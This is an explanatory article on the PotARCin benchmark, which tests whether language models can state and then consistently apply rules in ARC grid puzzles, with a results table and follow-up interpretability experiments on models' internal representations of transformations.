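If a model writes its rule as a program, a computer can run it on any number of new grids, and no human judge is needed. Writing this program is one of the five tests in PotARCin, which Beger and colleagues released in September 2026. In the others, the model judges whether five new pairs follow the rule, invents a valid pair, repairs a faulty one, and finds an input that gives a stated output. The table shows success rates on the 400 training puzzles from the first version of ARC, except in the last column, which covers P-ARC, a set of 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote.

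| Model | Usual query | Program | Judging pairs | Inventing a pair | Repairing a pair | Finding an input | All five tests | All five on P-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 79% | 76% | 88% | 86% | 88% | 58% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 74% | 84% | 77% | 84% | 85% | 47% | 6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 65% | 64% | 72% | 80% | 86% | 39% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 67% | 72% | 79% | 88% | 91% | 38% | 8% |
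| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 57% | 42% | 65% | 69% | 77% | 21% | 1% |

Kimi K2.5 does worst on the usual query but about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on all five tests together. The combined scores are lower partly because a model has to pass every test. If GPT-5.4's successes on the five tests were independent, it would pass all of them on 34% of puzzles, but it passes all of them on 47%. Most of the pairs that models are asked to judge are invalid, so a model that rejects every pair still scores 19% on the ARC puzzles and 16% on P-ARC, where MiniMax scored only 14%.

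Wrong rules caused most of the program failures. On the ARC puzzles, 84% of failed programs returned at least one wrong grid, and the rest crashed or did not load.

A model that writes a correct program may not use the same rule elsewhere. Beger and colleagues compared programs that solved a puzzle's demonstrations and query with the model's mistakes in judging pairs, inventing pairs and finding inputs. The program agreed with the mistake in 21% of cases and contradicted it in the rest. They see the contradictions as a sign that models can state a rule correctly but fail to apply it.

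But the model answered every question in a fresh context, so it couldn't see the program it had written earlier. It may have inferred a different rule the second time, which would be a failure of inference rather than application. Showing the model its own program before asking the other questions would help distinguish these failures.

In that 21% of cases, the program fits everything in the original puzzle but departs from the benchmark's rule on a new grid in the same way as the model's answer. This would happen if the model consistently applied a competing rule, although a flaw in the benchmark's own programs could also cause it. When the models found a wrong input for a stated output, the program agreed with the mistake in 73% of cases for Gemini and 65% for GPT-5.4, but when they misjudged a pair, it agreed in at most 15% of cases for any model. Many of the errors in finding inputs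 may therefore come from ambiguous puzzles.

Beger and colleagues chose 20 of the less trivial puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests, and ran the tests ten more times with new grids. The model failed at least once on 15 of the puzzles, but its programs gave correct answers on as many as 10,000 additional grids. It had evidently formulated the right rule for these puzzles at least once, and later failed when it tried to use the rule in other ways.

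Using different tests exposed failures more often than repeating one test. Five different tests exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for five repeats of a single test.

Most of the models ran at low reasoning effort, so the results understate what they can do. When the researchers turned off Claude's extended reasoning, its combined score fell from 38% to 22%, which suggests that allowing more reasoning might raise the scores. The P-ARC scores are also low partly because its puzzles are harder, since the models solved only 17% to 64% of its usual queries.

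### Working backwards from an output

Finding an input that produces a stated output was the easiest of the five tests for every model, even though it requires more than repeating a familiar step from input to output. One reason is that the scorer checks only one answer here, whereas it runs each program on hundreds of grids. Another is that many inputs may produce the same output. The scorer has to accept any of them, and the models often gave the simplest.

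In the puzzle with lines and rectangles, a model asked for an input that produces a given output could pass by copying the output. Its lines already reach across the grid and its blue rectangles stay blue, so the output is a valid input for itself under both the touching rule and the crossing rule. The question is useful only if blue rectangles are not allowed in the input. Then, after demonstrations of the touching rule, an output with a blue rectangle that a line touches but doesn't cross has a valid input, while a model that follows the crossing rule should find none.

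If the model does return an input, the researcher can run the intended rule on it and check whether it produces the stated output. If it doesn't, the model may again have made a drawing error, so the researcher should also check whether the competing rule produces that output.

### Looking for the rule inside the model

All these tests use a model's output to infer its rule. *ConceptARC at Scale* also examined the models' internal states. The researchers recorded Qwen3.5-27B's state at the end of the third demonstration, before the query, and averaged it over eight sets of demonstrations for each task. They measured how often a task's average state was closer to that of another task with the same action, such as recolouring or moving an object, than to that of a task with a different action (chance is 50%).

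In the early layers, tasks with similar layouts were close together. In later layers, the action mattered most, and the measure of organisation by action peaked at 73.4% in layer 39. Tasks with the same action might have been close together only because they look alike, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only tasks with similar grids. The figure fell only to 71.6%, while visual features alone gave 60%. VARC's learned task embeddings were even more strongly organised by action, at 86%.

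These results suggest that the models represent something about the transformation and not only the appearance of the grids. But the results are too coarse to identify a convention, because the crossing and touching rules both recolour rectangles and so count as the same action. The researchers also point out that the evidence is correlational, since a model may represent a property without using it to produce its answer.

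Researchers can test whether the internal states affect the model's answers by changing those states. *ConceptARC at Scale* suggests shifting a task's representation towards a different group and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. It cites a 2026 study in which Kharlapenko and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on the reasoning model QwQ-32B, using planning problems with disguised wording. Their results indicated that the action representations the model refined while reasoning helped it solve the problems.

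For the puzzle with lines and rectangles, a researcher could run the model twice on the same query, once after demonstrations where lines touch rectangles and once after demonstrations where lines cross them. They would then copy the internal state at the end of the touching demonstrations into the other run. If the model now turns the touched rectangle blue, that state encodes which rule to apply. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may use the demonstrations again later or infer the rule only while writing its reasoning.

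The same recordings could show why a model with a fixed convention fails. If its internal states do not differ between the two sets of demonstrations, the model has not encoded the evidence about touching. If they differ reliably but the answer stays the same, the model has encoded the evidence but does not use it. In that case, clearer demonstrations are unlikely to help, and further training would need tasks in which the touching rule determines the answer.
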